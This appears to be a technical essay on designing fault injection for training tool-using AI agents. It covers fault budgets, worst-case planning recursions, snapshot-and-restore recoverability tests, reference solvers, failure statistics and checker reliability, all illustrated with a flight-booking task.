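The number of failures can be a misleading guide to whether a system can recover. TigerBeetle is a database that stores copies of its data on several machines, called replicas. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes a case where every replica has lost six of its nine blocks of data, but at least one copy of each block survives somewhere. With three replicas, 18 of the 27 copies are gone, yet the replicas can restore everything from one another. If they instead lose only three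 copies, all of the same block, that block cannot be recovered.

A developer could therefore set the budget in spare calls instead of faults. In the booking, the adversary would have three units, and a timeout would use one while a reset at step t would use t. A timeout followed by a reset at step 2 would be within the budget, but a reset at step 4 would exceed it. This works when the developer knows how many calls every repair takes. Otherwise, the developer has to calculate the number by looking ahead from the current state.

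### Calculating the worst case

The earlier value V(s, k) is the best chance of success from state s with k calls left. Let V(s, k, b, c) be the best chance when an adversary picks the worst permitted faults, with b faults left in the budget and c clean calls still required before the next fault. A full cooldown lasts C clean calls.

V is 1 if the task is complete, and 0 if it is incomplete and no calls remain. In every other case,

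V(s, k, b, c) = maxₐ min{N(a), F(a)}

N(a) = E[V(s′, k − 1, b, max(c − 1, 0))]

F(a) = min_f E[V(s_f, k − 1, b − 1, C)]

The agent chooses a call a, and the adversary then decides whether to disturb it. N(a) is the agent's chance if the adversary leaves the call alone. In that case, the environment moves to a new state s′, the agent has one call fewer, the budget b stays the same, and the cooldown c gets one call shorter. F(a) is the agent's chance if the adversary uses its most damaging fault f. The environment then moves to the state s_f that the fault causes, the budget falls by one, and the cooldown starts again. The adversary can use a fault only if b is at least 1 and c is 0. E is the average over any randomness in the tools.

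The calculation works backwards from the end of the episode. With a budget of one reset, the agent's value just before step 4 is zero. Every booking must pass through step 4, so the value at the start is also zero. With a budget of three timeouts, the value at the start is one, and with four it is zero.

Mannor and colleagues proved that a recursion of this form, without the cooldown, gives the best worst-case policy. Adding a cooldown requires only one more counter. With a budget of three and a cooldown of two, the counters multiply the number of states by at most 4 × 3 = 12. The larger difficulty is the number of states in the environment itself. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* notes that this number grows dramatically once a planner has to allow for errors. It proposes planning for a small number of faults and replanning as the task proceeds, which can give nearly optimal results.

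The recursion also assumes that the agent learns of each fault right after it happens. Mannor and colleagues describe two cases in which this is realistic: an outside signal reveals the fault, as when a helicopter pilot sees a storm, or the fault produces a result that almost never occurs in normal conditions. A session reset fits the first case because the agent receives a message that the session has expired, but a slightly wrong price fits neither.

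Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard if nature fixes the deviations in advance and the agent can't observe them. Identifying dead ends is often NP-hard too. In a tool environment with hidden faults, V is still useful as an upper limit on the agent's real chance of success.

### A filter for each fault

The recursion suggests a stricter rule than a count. The injector allows a fault only if the agent's value afterwards, under the remaining budget, is still positive:

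V(s_f, k − 1, b − 1, C) > 0

With a budget of one reset, this rule blocks only the fatal resets at steps 4 to 6 of the booking. With a budget of two and no cooldown, it blocks every reset. Even after a reset at step 1, the agent has only two spare calls, so the adversary could use its second reset at step 3 to make the booking impossible.

That caution makes sense if nobody will check the second reset. If the injector checks every fault, however, it would block that reset when the time came. The first check then only has to establish that the agent could finish if nothing else went wrong:

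V(s_f, k − 1, 0, 0) > 0

This version allows all three survivable pairs of resets and blocks the others. Whatever the adversary does, the agent has a path to success after each fault. The developer no longer needs the budget to keep faults recoverable and can use it to control the episode's difficulty.

A positive value can still be very small if the tools also fail at random. A developer who wants the agent to succeed often enough to learn should require a higher value, such as one half. When faults are hidden, the calculation should use the agent's best chance of success given what it has seen.

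### Plans that survive n faults

Jensen and colleagues define an n-fault-tolerant plan as one that reaches the goal in every possible run with at most n faults. Their example is an aircraft with two engines, which can survive losing one engine but perhaps not both. The flight booking has a plan that tolerates three timeouts, but none that tolerates even one reset at an arbitrary step.

Jensen and colleagues find such plans by adding a fault counter to the state, much as the recursion does. One of their methods, for a single fault, builds a main plan and a recovery plan together, working backwards from the goal. It adds an action to the main plan only once the recovery plan covers every state that a failure of that action could cause. Without this check, the main plan could reach a state where one failure would be unrecoverable.

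They tested their methods on a model of Deep Space One, a NASA spacecraft. They could include only two of the four errors in the original model, because the electrical system had no backup for the others. Better planning can't repair a fault if the system has no spare part, and the same applies when an agent's only payment tool fails.

Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, calculate how many disturbances each state can withstand. They model a controller and its environment as two players who move through a graph of states, while disturbances occasionally override the controller's moves. Their algorithm gives each state a rank:

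1. A state gets rank 0 if the controller can't guarantee a win from it even without disturbances.
2. If a disturbance can lead from a state to one with rank r, the first state's rank is at most r + 1.
3. If the controller can't guarantee a win without risking a visit to a state of rank r or lower, its current state also has a rank of at most r.
4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 until the ranks stop changing. States that still have no rank can withstand any finite number of disturbances.

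A state with rank r can withstand r − 1 disturbances. At the start of the booking, the rank is 4 if the only faults are timeouts and 1 if they are resets. The rank for resets is low because of the third rule. A reset at step 1 does little harm, but the agent must pass through step 4 to complete the booking, and one reset there is fatal.

The rank minus one is the largest number of faults a developer can safely allow without checking individual faults. Neider and colleagues treat disturbances as rare and not hostile, but their guarantee holds however badly they are timed. It would therefore also hold against a fault adversary, as long as the graph includes every fault the adversary can use and the agent can see the current state.

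### Choosing a budget from real fault rates

A safe budget may still be unrealistic. Mannor and colleagues introduced their budget because earlier methods assumed that everything could go wrong at once, which made the resulting policies too cautious. If faults occur independently and m is the expected number in an episode, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the number of faults is no more than

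m + (L/3)(1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ)

If each of the booking's nine calls has a 5% chance of timing out, m is 0.45. For a probability of 95%, the formula gives 3.4, so a budget of three is enough. The formula is conservative, and an exact calculation gives a 99.9% probability of at most three timeouts per episode.

Mannor and colleagues tested different budgets on a simulated shop that orders stock each day for 100 days. About ten customers arrive on a normal day and 20 on a rare rush day. A policy designed for roughly the expected number of rushes did about as well as one given the actual probability of a rush. Policies designed for no rushes, or for a possible rush every day, did worse. The policies were calculated exactly, so the result doesn't show how a language model would respond to different budgets in training.

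### Stopping the faults and checking recovery

Engineers who test distributed databases often limit faults in a different way, by deciding when the faults stop. Jepsen, a tool for such tests, runs a process called the nemesis that injects faults while simulated clients use the database. In an example from its tutorial, Jepsen splits the network in two on a "start" command and reconnects it on "stop". In another example, the test passes if the final read contains every value that the clients successfully added.

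Like FoundationDB, the database TigerBeetle runs its real code in a simulator. At first, TigerBeetle's simulator injected faults at random and eventually repaired them all. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) explains how this hid bugs. Suppose one replica can send messages but can't receive any. It keeps calling for a new leader because it receives nothing from the current one, and if the other replicas respond each time, the database never gets any work done. In the simulator, the connection would eventually recover, and the problem would disappear before the test could detect it.

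TigerBeetle therefore added a second phase. After a period of random faults, the simulator picks a majority of the replicas, restarts any that have stopped and repairs the connections between them. It makes all other faults permanent. The healthy majority must then finish processing every transaction within a set time.

The new phase found a bug in which one replica was missing log entries 5 and 6. A second replica had only entry 6, and a third had only entry 5. The first replica alternated its requests between them so regularly that it always asked the second for entry 5 and the third for entry 6. In the earlier tests, a restart would eventually have reset the pattern and hidden the bug.

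If every fault eventually clears, an agent that keeps repeating a failing call can look as capable as one that switches to a working path. To distinguish them, a developer could stop injecting new faults partway through the episode, keep one complete path working and leave the existing faults on the other paths. In the version of the booking task with two payment tools, one tool could stay broken while the other works.

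Stopping early also guarantees that the agent can recover from timeouts and resets in the original booking, without a fault count or cooldown. If the adversary can inject these faults only during the first three calls, the agent always has six undisturbed calls left, enough to start again from nothing. The guarantee doesn't cover false replies, which can cause damage several calls later. The agent also never practises on later timeouts, many of which it could survive, and may learn to trust every tool after the third call. A higher call limit allows a longer period of faults.

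### Three limits in *Bench2Robust*

*Bench2Robust* tested how different limits affected a 4-billion-parameter model. It compared the base model with the full system, which combines reinforcement learning with recovery information in the prompt. Each call had a 40% chance of a random fault until the episode reached its limits. The table shows success rates on the 402 held-out tasks.

| Most faults per episode | Most in a row on one tool | Base model | Full system |
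|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 23.9% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 21.9% | 41.8% |

The full system did much better under the tightest limits, while the base model's score hardly changed. One likely reason is that when a tool can't fail twice in a row, a single retry always gets past a temporary fault, and the recovery information includes an instruction to retry at least once. But *Bench2Robust* changed both limits together, so the smaller total number of faults could also explain the gain.

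Loosening the limits from five faults to seven made little difference, perhaps because few episodes reached the higher cap. In an episode with ten tool calls, a 40% fault rate would produce more than three faults 62% of the time, more than five 17% of the time and more than seven only 1% of the time. Each score also comes from a single test round, so differences of about two points could be due to chance.

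The fault rate affected the base model more than the full system. With the limits fixed at five faults and two in a row, lowering the chance of a fault from 40% to 5% per call raised the base model's success rate from 21.6% to 53.2% and the full system's from 43.8% to 62.2%.

In all these comparisons, *Bench2Robust* changed the limits and fault rates only during testing, so the results show how a trained agent copes with different limits, but not which limits make training work best. The cap did rise from two faults to five during training, but the share of episodes that required switching tools doubled at the same time, so the effect of the cap isn't clear.

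Wu and colleagues varied only the failure rate during training and used no cap or cooldown. To measure the effect of a cap or cooldown, a developer would need to train several copies of the same model at the same fault rate, change only that limit, and test every copy on the same recoverable faults.

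## Testing recoverability in an environment that keeps state

A developer can calculate which faults leave the flight booking task solvable. Most tool environments are too large for that, because a database, a file system and a payment service can together be in more states than anyone could list. In those environments, it is more practical to inject the fault and see whether anything can still complete the task.

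### Snapshot, inject, solve, check, restore

Testing one fault takes five steps:

1. Run the agent up to the call that the fault will hit, and take a snapshot, a stored copy of the environment from which the episode can continue.
2. Inject the fault.
3. Let a reference solver, which may be a script or a model, try to finish the task with the tools, permissions and calls that the agent would have left.
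4. Check the final state, and also check the record of effects, a log of every change the tools made.
5. Restore the snapshot, then repeat with another attempt or another fault.

The two checks in step 4 catch different failures. A reservation can have the status "confirmed" while the log shows two charges on the card.

Training systems already take snapshots of this kind. *SPROUT* (2026) trains coding agents by branching from points partway through an attempt. After every turn, it saves the whole file system and the agent's conversation so far. It runs each command to completion and forbids background processes, so all lasting state is on disk and it doesn't need to save the computer's memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) trains agents that operate graphical programs, so it also has to save running processes, including the browser's memory.

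A partial snapshot can invalidate the test. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes agent frameworks that undo changes with Git, which restores the files but leaves running programs in their later state. In a database example from *Returning to Development States* (2026), the saved code changes lacked data that the checker needed. A full snapshot included it, but one attempt from that snapshot still failed because the new agent overlooked a remaining database update. In a recoverability test, such a failure would not be evidence that the fault was unrecoverable. The solver should therefore receive the agent's conversation as well as its files.

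### Scripts, stronger models and hints

A script makes a fixed list of calls, perhaps with a few branches. Kraishan used only tasks that came with an executable sequence of correct calls. This was one of three filters, and 312 of 400 candidate tasks passed all three. Such a script shows that the task is solvable without faults. To test a fault, someone also has to write the recovery, such as searching, holding and paying again after a session reset. Scripts take little compute to run, but the people who write them can usually see the hidden state. A script that issues the ticket straight after a payment timeout may succeed only because its writer knew that the charge had gone through.

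A stronger model can be more skilled than the agent while working from the same information. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of command-line tasks and had OpenAI's o3 attempt each one 16 times. They kept the tasks that o3 solved at least once, which were about half of them. o3 used the same kind of interface as the agents in training and never saw the private notes behind the tests. The filter ran each task from the beginning with no injected faults, but the same method would work from a snapshot.

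*CLI-Universe* (2026) keeps a task only if a solver with a hint completes it and another solver without the hint fails. A recoverability test doesn't need the second condition, because a fault is also recoverable if the solver without the hint recovers from it. Running both solvers under identical faults, as Tian and colleagues do, is still worthwhile because this isolates the effect of the hint.

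Some hints contain facts that the agent could never obtain. In some of Gupta's later experiments with *AgentFaultBench*, the injector hid the reply to a successful write, and a later message gave the agent the identifier from that reply. The software running the tools had received the reply before the injector hid it, but it would have had no identifier to pass on if the network had really lost the reply. A recovery that depends on such a message doesn't show that the agent could recover from a real loss.

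| Reference solver | What it knows that the agent doesn't | What one success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Often the hidden state, through its author | A path exists in fact |
| Stronger model with the agent's tools and conversation | Nothing about the episode | A path exists that uses only what the agent sees, unless the model guessed |
| Solver with a hint | Whatever the hint contains | A path exists for an agent that has the same hint |

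### Two snapshots that look the same

Guessing matters most after a lost reply. If a strong model has no ledger to check and guesses whether to pay again, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 16 attempts, so the fault would count as recoverable under the rule Gandhi and colleagues used.

A developer can use a second snapshot to reveal that the solver is guessing whether the charge went through. Both snapshots contain the same conversation, ending in the same timeout message, but the charge went through in one and never ran in the other. The same solver makes 16 attempts from each, without being told which is which.

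| What the solver does | Successes when the charge went through | Successes when it never ran |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Guesses | About 8 of 16 | About 8 of 16 |
| Reads a ledger, then decides | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

If a solver succeeds in 28 of the 32 attempts, it has almost certainly found out what happened, because a solver that can only guess would do that well less than once in 100,000 tests.

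A script can also pass this test, as long as it bases its decisions only on the tools' replies. If the same script succeeds from both snapshots, it can't be succeeding because its author knew the hidden state.

*SSCBench* points out that attempts with the same fault and outcome can differ in when the replies revealed the truth, so the log should also record that timing for each reply.

### What sixteen failures show

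One honest success proves that a path exists for that solver, whereas failures only limit how often it can succeed. If the solver succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest success rate that still fits n straight failures at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Straight failures | Success rate that remains possible |
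|---|---|
| 8 | Up to 31% |
| 16 | Up to 17% |
| 59 | Up to 5% |
| 299 | Up to 1% |

After 16 failures, the solver could therefore still have about a one-in-six chance of recovering, which would be enough for an agent to learn from the fault.

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs on each of those 83 tasks and solved seven tasks at least once. A developer who had labelled all 83 tasks impossible after eight failures would have been wrong about at least seven. The successes were rare, 10 in 664 runs, and the paper attributes them to repeated attempts rather than the modifications.

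The model failed the other 76 tasks in all 16 runs. They may be impossible or just too hard for a small model. More runs with the same model wouldn't show which, because the formula bounds only that model's success rate.

Repeated failure still justifies leaving a fault out of training, because that loses at most one useful exercise, but it doesn't justify rewarding the agent for stopping.

The checker can also cause failures by rejecting a known solution. *CLI-Universe* generated new tests for 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, and the official solutions passed them on only 91% of the tasks it sampled.

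*LegoEnv* (2026) uses a reviewing agent to investigate failures. Each task package contains a reference solution and eight failed attempts by a teacher model. The agent compares at least one of the strongest attempts with the checker's conditions, clause by clause, then decides whether the checker, the environment or the teacher caused the failure. The agent's instructions include a warning that the checker may report failure even when every requested change went through.

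### Ninety-six runs per task

Testing one fault at each of the booking's six steps, with 16 continuations each, takes 96 runs per task. Testing three kinds of fault raises this to 288, and a second snapshot for each lost reply adds more runs.

In *Environment Duels*, by Jin and colleagues, nine models at their highest reasoning settings played 12,960 episodes of up to 24 actions for an estimated $4,579, or about $0.35 per episode. At that price, 96 runs would cost $34 per task, or $34,000 for a training set of 1,000 tasks.

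Snapshots reduce the number of calls because continuations don't have to repeat those made before the fault. After a fault at step k of the booking, at most 9 − k calls remain, so the 96 runs use at most 528 calls, compared with up to 864 if each run started from the beginning.

Stopping at the first success saves more runs. For example, a solver that wastes one call in ten recovers from session resets at steps 1, 2 and 3 in 96%, 85% and 53% of attempts, so it needs about four runs in total to show that all three are recoverable. Resets at steps 4, 5 and 6 never produce a success, so they use all 48 of their runs. Almost all the runs therefore go to impossible faults, which in this case simple arithmetic would have ruled out without any runs.

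### Winnable but unfair

The benchmark in Jin and colleagues' *Environment Duels* has 90 environments with four starting states each, for a total of 360 instances. The team audited the instances that all nine models failed either with or without the hint.

This rule flagged three instances that no model had won without the hint. With the hint, eight models had won one of them and four had won each of the other two. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then separately examined the source code, the hint and the recorded attempts. Each model proposed a winning sequence of actions for every flagged instance, and the team replayed the sequences in the unchanged environment.

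Both models found winning sequences but judged all three instances invalid, and a manual review reached the same conclusion. In one instance, the player had to plan deliveries around deadlines that were revealed only after delivery. The other two shared an environment whose stated rule for temperature changes didn't match the code.

The audit shows why replaying a solution isn't enough to establish recoverability. Anyone who reads the source code can win these games, but a player who sees only the game's messages lacks a necessary fact or has been given a wrong one. Similarly, a script can succeed because its author knows that the charge went through, even if the agent can't tell that from the information it has.

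The audit examined only instances that all nine models failed, so it would miss an unfair instance that some model solved by luck in each condition. A developer who uses this method for faults should also inspect a sample of the instances the audit left out.

### What a snapshot leaves out

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared existing tools and found that sandbox snapshots restore local files and processes but not outside services. In one of its examples, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of the changes. Restoring the snapshot removes the report but leaves the corrections in place. In a recoverability test, the second continuation would then start from a database that the first had already changed.

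*Planarian* reduces this problem by storing a way to undo each supported remote change, such as the original values of overwritten rows. On a rollback, it restores the local machine and carries out the undo steps. *Planarian* added 1–3% to completion times in system and database administration tasks.

However, undoing a change doesn't always recreate the earlier state. A refund returns the money but leaves both the charge and the refund in the ledger, and an email can't be undone once the recipient has read it. Testing is safer with simulated services that run inside the sandbox, including an outbox that stores messages without sending them, because the snapshot then includes everything the agent can change.

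The developer has to restore the clock along with the files. Suppose the airline holds a seat for 15 minutes and each continuation takes two minutes. If 16 continuations run one after another without the clock being reset, the hold lapses during the eighth, and the later ones face a problem that the injected fault didn't cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends recording clock readings, random choices and outside replies so that a replay can use the same values.

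A request may also still be on its way when the developer takes the snapshot. The solver then checks the restored ledger, finds no charge, and pays again before the first charge arrives. Unless this delay is the fault under test, the developer should wait for all requests to finish before taking the snapshot.

*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* closes network connections when it restores a snapshot, so that every branch opens its own. It also compares what the agent sees and how the checker scores the task before and after the restore. But it warns that matching results don't prove the two states are the same when outside services or delayed events are involved.

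### Restoring can repeat an effect

The restore itself can go wrong. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five agent frameworks continue an interrupted run. According to its documentation, CrewAI won't repeat completed work, but in the tests it reran completed steps and repeated their external effects. LangGraph repeated recorded work after the operating system killed the process.

Parallel continuations are especially risky. Khan had several processes resume the same paused run at once, with an outside effect due to happen after the pause. In 36 of 40 test settings, the effect happened once for every process. If 16 continuations shared one payment ledger, they could produce 16 charges unrelated to the injected fault. This is another reason to give each continuation its own copy of the tools' state.

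*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replays tool replies instead of restoring the tools. It records every reply in a run without faults, then runs the agent again with the same replies except for one. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios, each one's pass or fail result stayed the same.

This method is less suitable for tools that keep state. The agent receives recorded replies only while it makes the same calls as in the first run, and after that its calls go to the live tools. In the booking example, the live ledger would already contain the payment from the first run, unless the developer had reset it.

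### No duplicates, but no answer

Counting effects isn't enough to show that a system has recovered. Xu demonstrated this in November 2026 with a small agent runtime, software that carries out a model's tool calls. The runtime could add an alert, update a ticket or change the status of a case. The system it acted on kept a separate log, so Xu could compare what had happened with what the runtime had recorded.

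The full runtime had three relevant protections. It recorded each action before sending it and attached an idempotency key to each request. After a crash, it checked the target for evidence that the action had taken effect, a step called reconciliation. This check could return yes, no or unknown.

Xu crashed the runtime just after an action took effect and before the runtime recorded that it was complete. With reconciliation off, the keys still prevented every duplicate, but the runtime couldn't determine after any of the 100 crashes whether the action had happened. With reconciliation on, it could determine this in all 100.

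A later experiment with lost or late replies had the same result. On Linux, the runtime without reconciliation produced no duplicates but recovered in none of 100 trials, while the full runtime recovered in all 100. Simpler versions with neither protection repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials.

A test that only counted duplicates would therefore have passed a runtime that left every outcome unresolved. In the booking example, the card would have exactly one charge, but the agent couldn't determine whether to issue the ticket. Checking the final state catches this problem if later steps depend on the unresolved one. If the lost reply belongs to the last call, the state is already correct, and the agent can only err in what it tells the customer.

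Reconciliation also depends on reliable records. When Xu made the runtime's storage fail, the runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it did not mark an action complete without saved evidence. The full runtime handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version.

The 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems had limited variety because they reused 96 saved model responses to 24 constructed cases. No model took part while the faults occurred, so the experiment tested only the software around the model.

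### Five moments to interrupt a call

Xu's crashes hit one particular gap. Jarmak lists five moments at which to interrupt a call that has an outside effect:

1. before the system sends the request
2. after it sends the request but before the effect happens
3. after the effect but before the reply arrives
4. after the reply but before the system records the result
5. after it records the result

A test that stops the process "about two seconds in" may hit any of them, so the injector should wait for a specific event.

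Jarmak also says that the test software must not give the recovering system information it wouldn't have in real use. For example, a reference solver shouldn't be able to read the injector's log, which would show whether the charge had run.

The other precaution is to run a naive system that, after an interruption, restarts from the first step without checking for earlier effects. It should cause a duplicate whenever the interruption came after the effect. If it doesn't, the test may be suppressing effects, leaking information or interrupting at the wrong moment. These recommendations come mostly from research on databases and other distributed systems, though Jarmak demonstrated a similar failure with an agent workflow. After a crash, a naive version requested the same code merge twice and reported success, while a guarded version requested it once and asked a person to look.

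### An invitation to a meeting that moved

Software may allow a restore that makes no sense for the task. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a scheduling assistant that has two subtasks. The first reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the second picks one and sends the invitations. Afterwards, the assistant discovers that the first subtask used out-of-date calendar data.

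The software can roll back the first subtask and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out and may be for a time that isn't on the new list. The restored state would then be technically valid but conflict with what the participants were told.

*DART* accepts a point in a subtask as a recoverable boundary only if it meets four conditions:

- **Decidable:** the system can tell exactly which run of which subtask failed.
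- **Closed:** the subtask had reached a complete hand-off at that point, with everything that later steps need.
- **Separable:** continuing from there repeats only work in the failed subtask.
- **Controllable:** the rules for outside effects allow a rollback to that point.

Before restoring, *DART* also checks whether any completed later work has used the failed subtask's output. In the calendar example, the invitations depend on the old list of times, so *DART* reruns the whole task instead of rolling back locally.

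Yang and colleagues compared this method with LangGraph's checkpoints. In the decisive case, a scheduling form where later work was already complete, restoring the LangGraph checkpoint never led to success. *DART* found an earlier point that worked and had to repeat one action. Restarting the task also worked, but repeated a median of 25.5 actions.

In a wider audit of 47 recovery decisions, *DART* allowed 35 rollbacks, none of them unsafe, and blocked 12, none of them needlessly. With a sample of 35, the true rate of unsafe rollbacks could still be as high as 8%, by the formula used above for repeated failures. The method also needs people to define the boundaries and the rules for effects in advance, and it covers only failures that the system can observe.

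The calendar example means that step 5 of a recoverability test has to restore the whole environment. If the booking task's developer restored only the seat hold, the next continuation would start with a charge for a seat that nobody had reserved. The same check applies to a solver that rolls back changes during its own recovery, since it could also leave the booking in that state.

### Two checkers for a GitLab task

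The test also needs a reliable way to judge the final state. *AgentFaultBench* runs its tasks on a real GitLab installation, isolated from other users. Gupta scores the result in separate parts. State completion means that the correct issue and report exist and everything else is unchanged. For process completion, the agent must also have read the source files, looked at the existing issues and verified the result. Full success also requires a correctly formatted final answer.

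These scores differ widely. Of 1,879 attempts with a known outcome, 318 reached the correct state but did not meet the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final answer, and 311 also skipped required reading. In one set of 32 attempts without faults, GPT-4.1 reached the correct state every time but met the full requirements in only 17.

Keeping the separate scores helps explain why a solver missed the training reward. A developer who saw only the full score might conclude that a fault had made the task impossible, when the solver had repaired the fault and then formatted its answer badly. The training reward still determines what counts as completing the task, so a recoverable fault has to leave the solver a way to earn it.

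Gupta also wrote a second checker that shares no code with the first. The two agreed on all 1,879 known outcomes, and both gave the expected answer in 241 constructed cases, including 32 with malformed or missing data. Another 65 planned attempts had no known outcome, mostly because the infrastructure failed, and Gupta left them as unknown instead of counting them as failures. A recoverability test should do the same, because a server crash during a continuation doesn't show whether the fault was recoverable.

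The checkers' agreement makes programming errors in the scoring less likely, but it can't reveal errors in the data, because both checkers read the same saved observations. If the software that collected those observations had missed a duplicate issue, both checkers would have missed it too.

### A procedure for testing faults

The parts above come from separate systems, and that they can be combined into one procedure for training faults is an inference. The evidence varies from step to step.

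1. **Write down what should happen before injecting the fault.** For a lost reply to the payment, the claim might be that the booking can still end with a valid ticket and exactly one charge. Jarmak takes this rule from tests of cloud storage systems.
2. **Rule out the obvious cases.** A reset that leaves fewer than six calls needs no solver. This follows from the definition of recoverability and needs no experiment.
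3. **Save the environment and the conversation together, with no request still running.** *SPROUT* uses paired snapshots in training. Including simulated services and the clock is an inference from what ordinary snapshots leave out.
4. **Restore the snapshot and finish the task without a fault.** Kaynar and colleagues run a fault-free attempt at every task for comparison. Running it from the restored snapshot is an inference from Khan's results, and would show whether the restore itself repeats an effect.
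5. **Inject the fault and let a stronger model continue, with the agent's tools and no hint.** Stop at the first success or after 16 attempts. Gandhi and colleagues tested this rule on whole tasks, but not on faults in the middle of an episode.
6. **Use two matching snapshots whenever a reply can get lost.** One solver has to succeed from both. This step is an inference from what it means for a fault to be recoverable on the agent's information.
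7. **Judge the final state, the record of effects and the required steps separately.** Gupta tested the split between state and procedure, and Xu tested the use of an independent record of effects.
8. **Sort the faults into three groups.** Train on those with a fair success, leave out those with only failures, and label a fault impossible only if its mechanism blocks every path. The audit of *Environment Duels* supports checking that a success is fair. The rest is an inference from the statistics, and no experiment has yet compared agents trained on faults sorted this way with agents trained on unsorted ones.
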